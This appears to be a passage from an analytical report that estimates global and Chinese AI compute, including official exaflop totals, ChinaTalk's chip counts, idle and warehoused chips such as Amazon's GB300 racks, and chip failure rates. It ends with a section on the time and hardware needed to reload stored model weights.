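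Counts by location also miss sites. Epoch AI's data on large data centres still cover a minority of the world's AI compute. According to a Federal Reserve note (2026), Epoch AI's data on Chinese clusters include only verified systems, so the totals are lower bounds. Adding up known buildings can therefore overstate how busy the chips are while undercounting them. Epoch AI's newer estimates by country instead use customs records and domestic production figures. They assign 72 percent of the AI compute since 2022 to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips made there. Customs records cover chips in buildings that no analyst has found, but they don't show whether the chips are plugged in.

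For a little over a year, the United States had a rule that could have filled some of these gaps. In an executive order signed in October 2023, President Biden directed the Commerce Department to require reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. The interim definition covered machines in one data centre, joined by networking of more than 100 gigabits a second, with a theoretical maximum speed of 10²⁰ operations a second for training AI. Because the definition used maximum speed, an idle cluster counted in full. Crated chips in a warehouse probably did not count, because the machines had to be connected.

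The order did not specify a number format, which left the threshold ambiguous by a factor of two. Reaching 10²⁰ operations a second takes about 101,000 H100s with 16-bit numbers but only about 51,000 with 8-bit ones. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules for quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finalized them when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

### China's official total

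China does publish a national figure, measured in exaflops (EFLOPS). One exaflop is a billion billion floating-point operations a second. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology put the country's "intelligent computing power", its term for AI compute, at 788 exaflops in mid-2025, according to Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会:截至今年6月底智能算力规模达788EFLOPS* (2025). An April 2026 release put it at 1,882 exaflops, more than twice as much, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026).

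Converting these totals into H100s requires knowing the number format. The China News Service (2026) report on the first quarter gives the 1,882 exaflops in FP16, a 16-bit format. The announcement of the 788 exaflops did not specify a format. Xinhua's *赋能千行百业 开启未来新篇* (2026) later gave 2,185 exaflops in FP16 for mid-2026, an increase of 177 percent in a year. Dividing 2,185 by 2.77 gives 789, so the earlier figure must also be in FP16.

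At the H100's 16-bit peak speed, one exaflop equals about 1,011 H100s.

| End of | Official total (exaflops, 16-bit) | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.80 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.61 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.90 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.21 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.62 million |

The December figure comes from 高 (2026), in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*, and the September one from 周 and 赵 (2026), in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*.

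The conversion depends on two assumptions about chips. The first is that the official total uses ordinary peak speeds. Nvidia also advertises a "sparse" speed, twice as high, for calculations in which the chip can skip certain zeros. If the ministry had added up sparse speeds instead, every figure in the last column would be half as large.

The other assumption is that a chip's 8-bit speed is twice its 16-bit speed, as the H100's is. This is true of most recent AI chips, so it usually doesn't matter which format an analyst chooses. But if a chip cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI compares its 16-bit speed with the H100's 8-bit speed, which gives the chip half the value it has in the table. If a quarter of China's capacity lacked 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI's rule would lower the March figure from 1.90 million to about 1.67 million H100e.

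A larger error comes from comparing the official total with supercomputer rankings. The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*, a reprint from the South China Morning Post, compares 1,882 exaflops with China's machines on the Top500 list. That list ranks supercomputers by a test that uses 64-bit numbers, which take far more computation. The article estimates that the 1,882 exaflops would be only 120 to 230 on that test. Chinese institutions have also stopped submitting their best machines to the list. The factor of 6,000 therefore mostly reflects different number formats and missing machines, so it is poor evidence of a hidden reserve.

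It is harder to establish which chips the ministry includes. The Beijing Municipal Government's *名词解释*, a glossary of data-centre terms, describes computing power as what servers are able to do. It defines utilisation separately, as the share of racks in use. This suggests that Chinese officials treat computing power as a capacity, although a city's glossary does not bind a national ministry. The ministry's own releases put the AI total next to a count of racks "in use" (14.45 million standard racks in March 2026), but that phrase describes the racks, and a rack can be in use while many of its chips are idle.

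The ministry most likely counts all chips installed in Chinese data centres at their full theoretical speed, whether or not they are in use. It probably leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It probably also leaves out chips still in crates, which would make its count narrower than Epoch AI's, which is based on sales. The total probably excludes ordinary servers. Interfax's *Китай намерен вчетверо увеличить общую производительность ИИ-систем к 2030 году* cites a Chinese official who put all the country's computing power at more than 3,100 exaflops, so the 2,592 exaflops for AI would be at most about 84 percent of it. The *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index*, from CAICT, a think tank under the same ministry, gave an older total of 135 exaflops for China, but this included general-purpose servers, so it doesn't belong in the same series.

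At least one increase in the series looks odd. The September 2026 total was 146 percent higher than a year earlier, which implies about 1,054 exaflops in September 2025. China would then have added 536 exaflops in the last quarter of 2025 but only 292 in the next. The December figure came from the National Data Administration, not the ministry, and the two may not count the same facilities. A growth rate that starts or ends in December 2025 is therefore less reliable than one between two of the ministry's figures.

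A private estimate nearly matches the official total but doesn't clearly confirm it, because the two series evidently cover different things or different dates. Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports that the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur project 2,576.5 exaflops for 2026, very close to the ministry's 2,592. That projection is 87.9 percent above the 2025 level, which puts 2025 at about 1,371 exaflops, well below the official 1,590.

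China's plans also use the nameplate measure. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports a target of 9,800 exaflops by the end of 2030, equivalent to about 9.9 million H100s. A province could help meet this target by installing chips that nobody uses. Officials seem aware of the problem. The chief engineer of the think tank behind the older white paper told a conference in September 2026 that policy attention had moved from building facilities to whether companies can find and use them. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) had already noted that loads at AI facilities vary widely.

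### ChinaTalk's count of chips

Official totals omit rented foreign chips, and Epoch AI keeps smuggled ones separate. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, tries to include everything. ChinaTalk published two estimates on consecutive days in 2026. Aqib Zakaria added up the supply of chips, and Nick Corvino worked backwards from the demand for computing.

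| Source of supply | Median (H100e) | Range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Zakaria's rule resembles Epoch AI's sales rule, and he takes many of his numbers from Epoch AI. He counts a chip from the moment a Chinese buyer gets it. He doesn't deduct chips that have burnt out or check whether anyone has installed the chips he counts. This matters most for smuggled chips, because Nvidia will not service them and it is unclear how many work in large clusters.

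Legal imports are the most certain part of the estimate. About three-quarters of those chips are H20s, which Nvidia slowed down to satisfy American export rules. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, but they come to only 224,000 H100e. However, the H20 has fast memory, and Zakaria thinks it may be better than an H100 at serving a trained model to users. A count in H100e therefore undervalues these chips for inference. Epoch AI has since started a separate index for this reason. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

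The smuggling estimate is much weaker. Zakaria's figure for 2025 comes from a simulation that repeatedly draws each uncertain input at random and records the spread of results. Its median was 240,000 H100e until news broke of an alleged plot to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. He then raised the lower bound, and the median rose to 312,000. The estimate grew by 30 percent after one criminal case, so it probably depends more on what investigators have found than on how many chips crossed the border. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling is somewhat higher, although each median lies within the other estimate's range.

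Rented chips are the largest and least certain item. They belong in an estimate of what Chinese companies can use this month, but they are already in the totals of the cloud companies that own them. Anyone who uses ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million for China and Epoch AI's ownership data for America will count many of them twice.

The limits of the range for the total are the sums of the four low ends and the four high ends. The true number would be near either limit only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If the errors are mostly independent, the range is too wide for the 90 percent confidence ChinaTalk gives it. But the four estimates share some inputs, and the limits are partly guesses, so a wide range is fairly sensible.

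### ChinaTalk's count of work

Corvino's estimate is the only one here that starts from what chips do. ChinaTalk gives these steps:

1. **Inference.** Chatbots, business software, video generation, recommendations, surveillance and other uses need the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running without a break.
2. **Spare room for inference.** Demand falls at night, and operators keep capacity for busy hours. Assuming that installed inference chips are 55 percent busy, they must number about 431,000 H100e.
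3. **Training.** Chinese developers use about 298 million H100e-hours a year. If a training cluster is active for four months a year and is 80 percent busy during them, each chip supplies 2,336 hours, so training needs about 128,000 H100e.
4. **Minimum fleet.** Together these come to about 558,000 H100e.
5. **Everything else.** Many other chips are in transit, in reserve or not yet fully online. Assuming that 20 percent of the whole fleet is in use, Corvino divides 558,000 by 0.2 and gets 2.8 million.

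The last step multiplies the answer by five, based only on conversations with other people and the range they commonly suggest. Corvino considers anything from 10 to 30 percent plausible. At 10 percent the fleet is 5.6 million H100e, and at 30 percent it is 1.9 million.

The match at 2.8 million proves rather little, even though the two authors did not compare numbers until both had finished. Four-fifths of the demand estimate consists of chips whose existence Corvino infers from his assumption about how many are idle. Had he assumed that 15 percent of chips were in use instead of 20, which is well within his range, he would have reported 3.7 million. One could equally take Zakaria's total as given, divide Corvino's 558,000 chips in use by it, and conclude that China uses 20 percent of its chips. Together, the two articles can support an estimate of the fleet or of the idle share, but not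 both. Corvino himself says that both authors may be wrong in ways that cancel out.

The estimates also cover different sets of chips. Corvino applies his 20 percent to every chip that China has purchased, while Zakaria's total includes 1,026,000 H100e that are rented abroad. Without the rented chips, Zakaria's total is about 1.8 million, and the demand estimate is more than 50 percent too high. The mismatch may matter less than this suggests, because some of the work in Corvino's count must run on foreign chips. If foreign chips did a third of that work, the rest would need about 372,000 H100e in China, which is again about 20 percent of 1.8 million. Neither article has enough information to determine how the work is divided.

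A more basic problem is that the last step counts idle time twice. Corvino describes the 20 percent as the share of all purchased chips that are doing anything at a given moment, and he sets it so low partly because training chips sit idle between runs. But steps 2 and 3 have already allowed for quiet nights and idle training clusters. The work itself needs only 237,000 H100e for inference and, averaged over the year, about 34,000 for training. Dividing that total of 271,000 by 0.2 gives a fleet of less than 1.4 million. However, 271,000 seems too low a count of active chips, since a chip waiting for its memory is still doing something. Including such chips would put the answer somewhere between 1.4 and 2.8 million.

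China's official total is a better check on the supply count. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 1.8 million H100e, excluding rented chips. The official series converts to 1.6 million at the end of 2025 and 1.9 million three months later. Neither number depends on an assumption about idle chips, and both should exclude foreign clouds. The match doesn't prove the supply count is right, because nobody outside the Chinese government seems to know whether the official total includes smuggled chips. Without them, ChinaTalk's figure would drop below 1.4 million.

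The assumed idle share also affects forecasts. ChinaTalk calculates that if Chinese demand for inference grew fivefold in 2026, the fleet would reach about 11 million H100e. That calculation keeps the share in use at 20 percent, so China would have to buy four idle chips for every one it needed. But the minimum fleet for that much work, by the same method, is about 2.3 million H100e, fewer than the 2.8 million ChinaTalk thinks China can already use. If most of those chips are idle and fit to run, China could meet a fivefold rise in demand without buying more.

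## How much AI compute is idle, and how fast could it be used?

Epoch AI estimates that between a fifth and two-fifths of the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025 was not yet running. Nobody has measured how many of the running chips had no job assigned, so there is no reliable total for idle compute. How fast the idle chips could be used is easier to estimate, because it depends mostly on why they are idle.

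| Why the chip is idle | What is missing | Likely restoration time |
|---|---|---|
| Pause between training runs | A job | Minutes to days |
| Reserve for busy hours | Nothing, at quiet hours | Minutes, but only until demand returns |
| No electricity | Power, and often cooling | Weeks to months if other machines make room; up to three years if the site needs new supply |
| Badly placed data centre | Work that tolerates the distance | Hours to days |
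| Badly built data centre | Better networking, software or staff | Months |
| Broken chip | A restart, a repair or a spare | Minutes to weeks, or never |
| Retired chip | Rack space, power and reinstallation | Weeks to months |

The time needed to get new electricity is based on actual projects. The other times are mostly estimates based on the work involved, since owners rarely publish how long they take to restart or convert a cluster.

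### What a chip needs before it can work

The newest AI chips arrive as whole racks. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 holds 72 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, and 36 ordinary processors. According to Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026), from a newsletter on the economics of AI hardware, the rack weighs nearly 4,000 pounds in its crate and draws about ten times as much power as a conventional company rack. It is cooled entirely by liquid, so an owner can't simply install it in an old server hall. The price in recent purchase orders was just under $5.0 million. Getting the rack running brings the cost to about $5.7 million, even in a building already suited to AI, not counting storage and the main network switches.

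The electricity supply has to cover more than the racks. TechRadar's *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed* reports an estimate by Rod Evans of Nvidia that cooling, power distribution and conversion take 20 percent of a site's electricity, and that badly configured racks, failures and restarts take another 10 percent. Evans also said that a customer who signs for 100 megawatts would be lucky to get 93. Nvidia presented these figures with Vertiv, which sells power and cooling equipment meant to reduce such losses, so neither company has much reason to understate them.

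Training also needs a fast network, because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly and a slow link can delay all of them. Software can be an obstacle even when the hardware is fine. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese AI chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and expects Chinese developers to keep training on Western chips when they can get them. Some Chinese chips may therefore be idle because engineers would rather not use them.

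Long training runs also require staff and spare parts. Meta had 268 GPU-related failures in 54 days, or about five a day, while training its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s, according to figures that Epoch AI cites. At the same rate, a cluster of 72,000 GPUs would have about 22 a day. Without a trained maintenance crew, an owner could probably turn on a long-idle cluster of that size but would have trouble keeping a training run going for a month.

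### Pauses and quiet hours

Chips that already have all this can start fastest. TechRadar's *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle* argues that a company may use its cluster hard for a few weeks and then leave it largely idle until the next training run. The Information also calls training "bursty". ChinaTalk's estimate of Chinese demand assumed that training clusters were active for four months a year.

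Leading AI developers seem unlikely to leave much compute idle for long between large training runs. Epoch AI's analysis of media reports indicates that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to serving users or training released models. A developer with experiments waiting can run them between large training runs. Long idle periods are more plausible at companies that train models only occasionally, or at data centres that depend on a few customers.

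A large developer's managers could stop the experiments in an afternoon to free chips for an emergency project. The new job might need days of testing before it ran properly on so many chips, but the developer would not need to build a new data center.

Chips kept in reserve for busy hours are harder to count. Suppose an operator has 100 chips for answering users' requests, and on average 55 of them are busy, the share ChinaTalk assumed for China. If 90 are busy at the evening peak, only 10 are free all day. On average another 35 are idle, though that number changes with demand. The operator could use them for short jobs at night, but a training run that needs the same chips for weeks would make the service slower or unavailable.

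Better software can turn some of this reserve into steady capacity. *Alibaba Cloud says it cut Nvidia AI GPU use by 82%*, a forum discussion of a paper from the Chinese company, concerns a system that assigns chips to models as requests arrive. Otherwise, a chip may sit idle while holding a rarely used model in memory. The 82 percent saving applies to serving many models from a shared pool, not to Alibaba's whole fleet. But it suggests that chips an operator lists as assigned may include a large reserve, which a software update could release without any deliveries or construction that an outsider could notice.

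### Why utilisation figures disagree

According to TechRadar, Cast AI, which sells software for cutting waste in cloud computing, found that 95 percent of GPU capacity was unused across about 23,000 clusters that companies run on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. The TechRadar writer works for io.net, which connects customers with other people's underused GPUs, so both Cast AI and the writer have a commercial interest in idle chips.

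The number may still be right for the clusters Cast AI examined, since companies do rent GPUs for peaks in demand that seldom come, or forget to return them. But it doesn't support the article's further claim that OpenAI and its rivals are hoarding chips, because a laboratory with a queue for every chip has little in common with a bank that rents eight GPUs for a trial chatbot.

Some similar-sounding figures measure how much of their capacity chips use while assigned to a job, rather than how many chips are free. xAI's chips reportedly achieve about 11 percent of their peak speed. An executive of Ciena, which sells networking equipment, told City AM that GPUs spend half their time waiting for data. City AM's headline, *Half of AI's most expensive chips are sitting idle, says tech expert*, describes these chips as idle, although they are already assigned to jobs.

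| Figure | What it is a share of | Could the owner give the rest a new job today? | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent used | GPU capacity in company cloud clusters | Mostly yes | Cast AI, which sells software to cut waste |
| 11 percent used | Peak speed of xAI's chips | No, if the chips are already busy | Press reports |
| 20 percent used | All the chips China has bought, at a given moment | Only those installed and working | An assumption in ChinaTalk |
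| 50 percent waiting | Working time of GPUs | No | Ciena, which sells networks |
| 70 percent used | Electricity entering a data centre | No | Nvidia, speaking alongside Vertiv |

Suppose a company owns 1,000 chips, and at a typical moment 200 of them are running jobs at 40 percent of peak speed. Its utilisation is 20 percent measured by chips in use and 8 percent measured as a share of all the chips' combined peak speed. Only the 800 chips without jobs are idle compute.

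The unused speed of busy chips can still matter over a longer period. The 10,000 H100s that could reach the EU's threshold in about 23 days at 50 percent of peak speed would need about 106 days at 11 percent. An owner who raised utilisation from 11 to 40 percent would get 3.6 times as much work from the same chips, which is more than many owners could gain by installing all the chips they have in storage. Engineers would need time to do this, perhaps months, and might not succeed. An assessment covering a year should allow for some improvement, but should treat it as a forecast about software and keep it separate from the count of idle chips.

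### Amazon's racks

Amazon is the best-documented recent case of a company with chips but no electricity for them. On 20 October 2026, Business Insider published internal August emails from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. According to Infobae, AWS expected to receive about $5 billion worth of GB300 racks in August, and one email projected another $3 billion a month for the foreseeable future.

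Ekonomim's *Amazon milyarlarca dolarlık yapay zeka sistemini aldı ancak çalıştıramıyor* explains that AWS had usually taken ownership of finished racks when they reached a data centre, but a new process called Early Rack Receipt let it take and pay for some of them earlier. This helped AWS secure scarce equipment ahead of competitors, but it also meant that racks could arrive before their sites were ready. Some AWS data centres had floor space for more racks but no power to run them, so finished machines went to intermediate warehouses. At least one team had no clear way to get its incoming racks into data centres.

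Amazon disputed the interpretation. According to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On*, a spokesperson told Business Insider that keeping finished hardware close to where it would be installed was "best business practice" and that the company had systems for tracking it. Amazon also denied that it lacked an overall plan for deploying the racks, but didn't say how many were waiting or for how long.

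Báo Mới's *Amazon mua máy chủ AI hàng tỷ USD* points out that the $5 billion is the value of expected deliveries, not of the idle chips, and that no public figure shows how much equipment was in warehouses. Some of the August racks may have been used immediately, while racks from earlier months may also have been idle.

Still, the size of the delivery can be estimated from the price of a rack and its power draw, which is up to 142 kilowatts according to Nvidia's documentation. Lockwood, who writes about supercomputers, gives a rumoured price of $3.7 million to $4 million for a rack, while a source told Tom's Hardware $6 million to $6.5 million.

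| Price per rack | Racks for $5 billion | GPUs | Power for the racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.7 million (Lockwood's lower figure) | 1,350 | 97,000 | 192 megawatts |
| $5.0 million (Data Gravity) | 1,000 | 72,000 | 142 megawatts |
| $6.5 million (Tom's Hardware's upper figure) | 770 | 55,000 | 109 megawatts |

Data Gravity's price is probably the best of these because it comes from actual purchase orders. But the orders were small, and Amazon presumably gets a discount, so the number of racks may be somewhat above 1,000. If cooling and conversion take 20 percent of a site's electricity, as Nvidia estimates, 142 megawatts of racks need about 178 megawatts from the grid.

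Each of these GPUs equals about 2.5 H100e by Nvidia's specifications, so 72,000 of them equal roughly 180,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes for Google, at 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon's idle stock would have been small compared with the world's new supply even if every rack in the August delivery had gone to a warehouse.

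The monthly deliveries are a bigger problem. At $5 million a rack, $3 billion a month buys 600 racks, which need about 85 megawatts. A year of deliveries would need roughly one gigawatt, before cooling. Cleanview's *Amazon is building 44 GW of data centers* compares satellite images of Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, from March 2024 and March 2026, and reports that the company built one gigawatt there in those two years. Amazon would need another campus of about that size every year just for these racks. It has far more capacity under development, but a site planned for 2029 can't power racks when they arrive in 2026.

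### How long electricity takes

Amazon used to build nearly all its American data centres in Virginia, Ohio and Oregon, where utilities had spare power. Within two years that spare power had run out, according to Cleanview, and Amazon has since started development in 13 new states. In West Texas it faces a shortage of plumbers and electricians. AWS's head of infrastructure told his staff that the company would have to build housing for construction workers, who would stay for the two or three years the projects take.

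Other owners have similar delays. TechRadar's *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 canceled or delayed* cites a Bloomberg report that between a third and a half of the American data centres planned for that year were likely to be late or cancelled. Developers had planned 12 to 16 gigawatts, but only 5 were under construction. *What are dark GPUs* (Singh, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects American data centre developers to be 32 gigawatts short through 2028, or 34 percent of what they need. That shortage affects planned sites, and many of their chips don't exist yet.

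Some projects go much faster. xAI says it built the first stage of its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days, using an existing factory building. Where power and cooling are ready, installation can take weeks, as CoreWeave's experience shows. Epoch AI has assumed an average delay of three months between a chip's sale and its first use, and tested delays of one to six months. It says the assumption rests on "loose priors". Three months may be a reasonable average for the whole market, but it would be a poor estimate for a warehoused rack whose intended site needs a new power plant.

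An owner in a hurry could also switch off older machines and use their electricity to run the new ones. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke cites figures according to which Nvidia's B100 draws twice the power of the A100, a chip from 2020, and does five times the work. Replacing A100s with B100s would then yield 2.5 times as much computing from the same electricity. Each B100 would displace two A100s, so the net gain would be 60 percent of the new chip's capacity. An estimate that counts crated chips as zero until new power arrives is therefore too low for any owner with old chips to displace.

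Amazon's cloud chief said in February 2026 that AWS had never retired an A100 server. These older machines still earn rent, which may be why Amazon has kept them while newer racks sit uninstalled. Many of the halls that house them may also lack liquid cooling, so replacing them with newer racks would take building work. In an emergency, a government or a determined owner could probably ignore the lost rent, but would still have to install the cooling.

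Amazon has little reason to hold back chips it could run. If it writes off $5 billion of racks evenly over five years, they lose about $83 million in value every month, whether or not they are switched on. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, says Amazon cannot meet all its demand in 2026. The racks in storage probably reflect a delivery problem, and most should be working within a year or two.

Estimates for the whole industry are much weaker. Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI boom, guessed in September 2026 that $200 billion to $300 billion worth of chips were in storage or without power. At GB300 prices, that would be about 3 to 4 million GPUs, or 7 to 11 million H100e. Epoch AI's assumptions about delays imply that 4 to 8 million H100e were not running at the end of 2025, and sales have grown since, so Zitron's total isn't absurd. But most of the chips in Epoch AI's estimate were in ordinary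 transit and installation. Zitron's guess would support his claim that companies buy chips faster than they can use them only if the chips had been waiting much longer than usual.

### China's empty data centres

China is often said to have the opposite problem, with electricity and buildings but too little work for the chips. In March 2025, a report by MIT Technology Review popularized the claim that up to 80 percent of China's newly built computing resources were unused, citing two Chinese publications, Jiazi Guangnian and 36Kr. Many later retellings have applied the figure to the whole country's capacity.

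ChinaTalk's assumption that China uses 20 percent of its chips is probably not independent evidence that 80 percent of the capacity was idle. The assumption rests on what other people told its author, and by 2026 some of them had presumably read the 80 percent claim.

Several causes were plausible at the time. Local governments and companies with little AI experience had rushed to build data centres, some of which were poorly suited to training large models. Others were far from their customers. Under a national programme called East Data, West Compute, China put data centres in its west, where electricity is plentiful, although most demand is in the east. Distance matters little for training, but it delays answers to users. Remote sites therefore lost some of their value when demand moved from training to inference, even if all their equipment worked.

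The 2025 figure also describes a much smaller fleet. China's official total was equivalent to 0.80 million H100s in June 2025 and 2.62 million in September 2026. Suppose that 80 percent of the earlier total was idle, which goes further than the original claim, and that all of it stayed idle. The idle share in September 2026 would then be 24 percent if every chip added since June 2025 were in use, and still 80 percent if the new chips were idle at the same rate as the old ones. Nobody outside the operators has the data to tell which is closer to the truth.

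There are a few weak signs of higher demand. The commentator kdwalmsley, in *"Experts" wrong again*, claims that global technology companies now rent China's excess data centres because they cannot get enough power elsewhere. That would be an important change, but one newsletter is limited evidence. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists a large site in Inner Mongolia as operational in November 2026, with about 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts for its computers, and projects 141,000 H100e by early 2028. Huawei would be unlikely to expand in the region if it expected the chips to stay unused. However, Epoch AI relies partly on satellite images of cooling equipment, which help show a site's capacity but not whether its chips are in use.

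If the idle chips work, China could use them sooner than Amazon can use its crated racks, because the chips already have power. A remote site could take a training job within days. It could also generate training data or process documents overnight, since these jobs tolerate a slow connection. If a site is badly built and its network is too slow for large training runs, the owner has to rebuild it or move the chips, either of which probably takes months. Small jobs could still run there in the meantime.

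Idle chips spread across many small sites are also less useful for training than the same number at one large site. Ten idle clusters of 1,000 chips each could serve roughly as many users as one cluster of 10,000, but joining them for a single training run over long-distance links would be slow and difficult. A count of total idle compute doesn't show this difference, so a list of the largest idle clusters and how their chips are connected would be more informative.

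### Broken, ageing and retired chips

AI chips can fail, and a common claim is that one in heavy use lasts three years at most. Goedecke traced this claim to a social media post quoting an unnamed Google architect. The quotation seems to have come from a paid interview for investors, in which experts have an incentive to sound certain. But Google has said it runs eight-year-old TPUs at full utilisation.

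Older supercomputers provide better data. Titan, at Oak Ridge in the United States, had 18,688 Nvidia GPUs. Researchers found a mean time between failures of 2.9 years per GPU, according to Epoch AI. If every failure had destroyed a chip, nearly two-thirds would have been lost within three years. But in the best-cooled part of the machine, more than 95 percent survived that long. After six years, survival there ranged from just over 60 to above 90 percent, depending on a chip's position. Many failures must therefore have been temporary, and good cooling helped chips last.

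Meta's failure data imply one failure per GPU every nine years. Epoch AI used a central estimate of five years for average chip life, with a spread of a year and a half. It estimated that the Nvidia chips still working at the end of 2024 were equivalent to about 3.9 million H100s. Assuming an average life of three years lowered the estimate to about 3 million, while assuming nine years made little difference. Epoch AI estimated that chip failures had removed about 7 percent of installed Nvidia computing power, and at most 27 percent. The share is low mainly because most of the computing power was new.

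Both failure records describe professionally maintained chips, and a fleet without repairs would do worse. At Meta's failure rate, if no one fixed or replaced failed chips, about 10 percent would be unusable after one year and 28 percent after three. At Titan's rate, nearly 30 percent would be unusable after the first year. These estimates are relevant to smuggled chips and to any neglected site without spare parts. They are pessimistic in one respect, because a restart fixes some failures.

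None of this measures how chips age in storage. A chip that is switched off isn't exposed to the heat of constant use, but damp, poor handling or a leaking cooling system could still damage it, and the owner may not find out until the first test. It would be sensible to test a sample of chips that have been stored for years before assuming that nearly all of them work.

Many retired chips still work. Titan, for example, could have kept running when its operators replaced it. Old chips can also stay in service for a long time. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) still tracks 41,208 A100s in known clusters, compared with 460,904 chips from the newer Hopper generation. Its count misses chips that went to less visible buyers.

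Owners can resell retired chips, and databases track these sales poorly. Epoch AI reasons that if chips leave their first data centre after three years, second-hand chips make up less than a twelfth of all Nvidia computing power, because the total has grown about 2.3-fold a year. Missing them causes little error in a comparison between the United States and China, but in an estimate of what a small company or a criminal group could run, a few thousand cheap A100s may be most of the capacity.

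## How fast can a stored model be brought back, and what would it add?

A developer with free chips and software that still works can probably reload a stored model within hours. In the documented cases, most of the delay came from decisions and safety work. How much the model then adds depends largely on its age, although newer methods can improve old weights.

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). But a finished model with a trillion parameters, or weights, can fit on 14 older chips. A small company with second-hand A100s could run one if it had the files.

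### What has to be in the files

The weights take up nearly all the space, but a computer cannot run them alone. It also needs:

- a configuration file, which gives the number and size of the network's layers so that software can put each weight in its place;
- the tokenizer, which turns text into numbered pieces and turns the model's output back into text;
- the format used in training to mark where a user's message ends and the model's answer begins;
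- serving software, which spreads the weights over the chips and schedules requests;
- any tools the model relies on, such as a web browser or a place to run code.

The first three are tiny, but losing them can cause serious problems. With the wrong tokenizer, a model receives the wrong number for almost every piece of text and produces nonsense. The effect of missing tools is less obvious because the model still answers questions, but an assessor who assumed that it could work through a long programming task would overstate what it can do without them.

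Resuming an interrupted training run requires more than the model's weights. The usual training methods keep two running averages for each weight, which help determine how much to change it at the next step. In a common setup, these averages and a high-precision copy of the weight take 12 bytes, several times as much as the weight takes in a finished model. The developer also needs the training code, the data, and a record of how far the run had got. For reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards good results, the developer needs the tasks and the grading software as well.

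All of this is necessary only for continuing the same run exactly. The weights are enough to start a new stage of training, because the running averages can build up again from zero. People who adapt open-weight models routinely start from the weights alone. A thief who took only the finished weights could therefore train the model further.

### Moving and loading a trillion parameters

Take a model with 1.05 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each.

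1. **Size.** The weights take up 1.05 trillion bytes, or 1.05 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk.
2. **Transfer.** That is 8.4 trillion bits. A link that carries 100 gigabits a second, which is common inside data centres, moves them in 84 seconds.
3. **Memory.** An 80-gigabyte chip holds 80 billion of those bytes, so the weights need at least 14 chips. An operator would probably use 16, or two standard servers of eight, because the model also needs memory for the conversations it is handling.

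| Bytes per parameter | Size of the weights | Transfer at 100 gigabits a second | Fewest 80 GB chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.525 terabytes | 42 seconds | 7 |
| 1 | 1.05 terabytes | 84 seconds | 14 |
| 2 | 2.1 terabytes | 168 seconds | 27 |

Even slow equipment could load the model within a few hours. A single hard disk that reads 250 megabytes a second would take 70 minutes, and a one-gigabit office connection would take about two hours and 20 minutes. The full state needed to resume training, at 12.6 terabytes, would cross the fast link in about 17 minutes. But training would need far more chips than running the model. At about 16 bytes per parameter, training needs at least 210 chips with 80 GB of memory each, not counting memory for intermediate results. Methods that leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra ones need much less memory.

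Other steps therefore almost always take longer than copying. The owner may first have to take chips from other work, and the old serving software may not run on new chips. The available chips may also not support the number format of the saved weights. The A100, for example, has no circuits for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, so weights saved in that format need conversion before or while they run. The operator should then give the model a fixed set of questions and compare the results with old records, because a faulty conversion can make a model slightly worse without stopping it from running.

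| Condition of the model | Work needed | Likely technical time |
|---|---|---|
| Closed to customers but still running | Reopen access | Minutes to hours |
| Stored near suitable chips, with working software | Free the chips, load and test | Minutes to a day |
| Stored offline, with outdated software | Copy, adapt the software and test | Days to weeks |
| Saved partway through training | Train further and test | Days to months |

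These times are estimates based on the work involved, because developers rarely publish how long a reload takes. In *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, commenters disagreed about how much it would take to restart old models from time to time. One proposed doing so, but another expected it to have most of the costs of running the models permanently. A third thought a monthly run would take negligible compute, unless the old software proved difficult to install.

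The third commenter is probably right about the compute, and the doubt about software is a good reason to test reloading. A developer that reloads its retired models once a year knows roughly how long it takes. An assessor should ask when each stored model last ran, because a developer that has not tried since 2024 is guessing.

### Restorations so far

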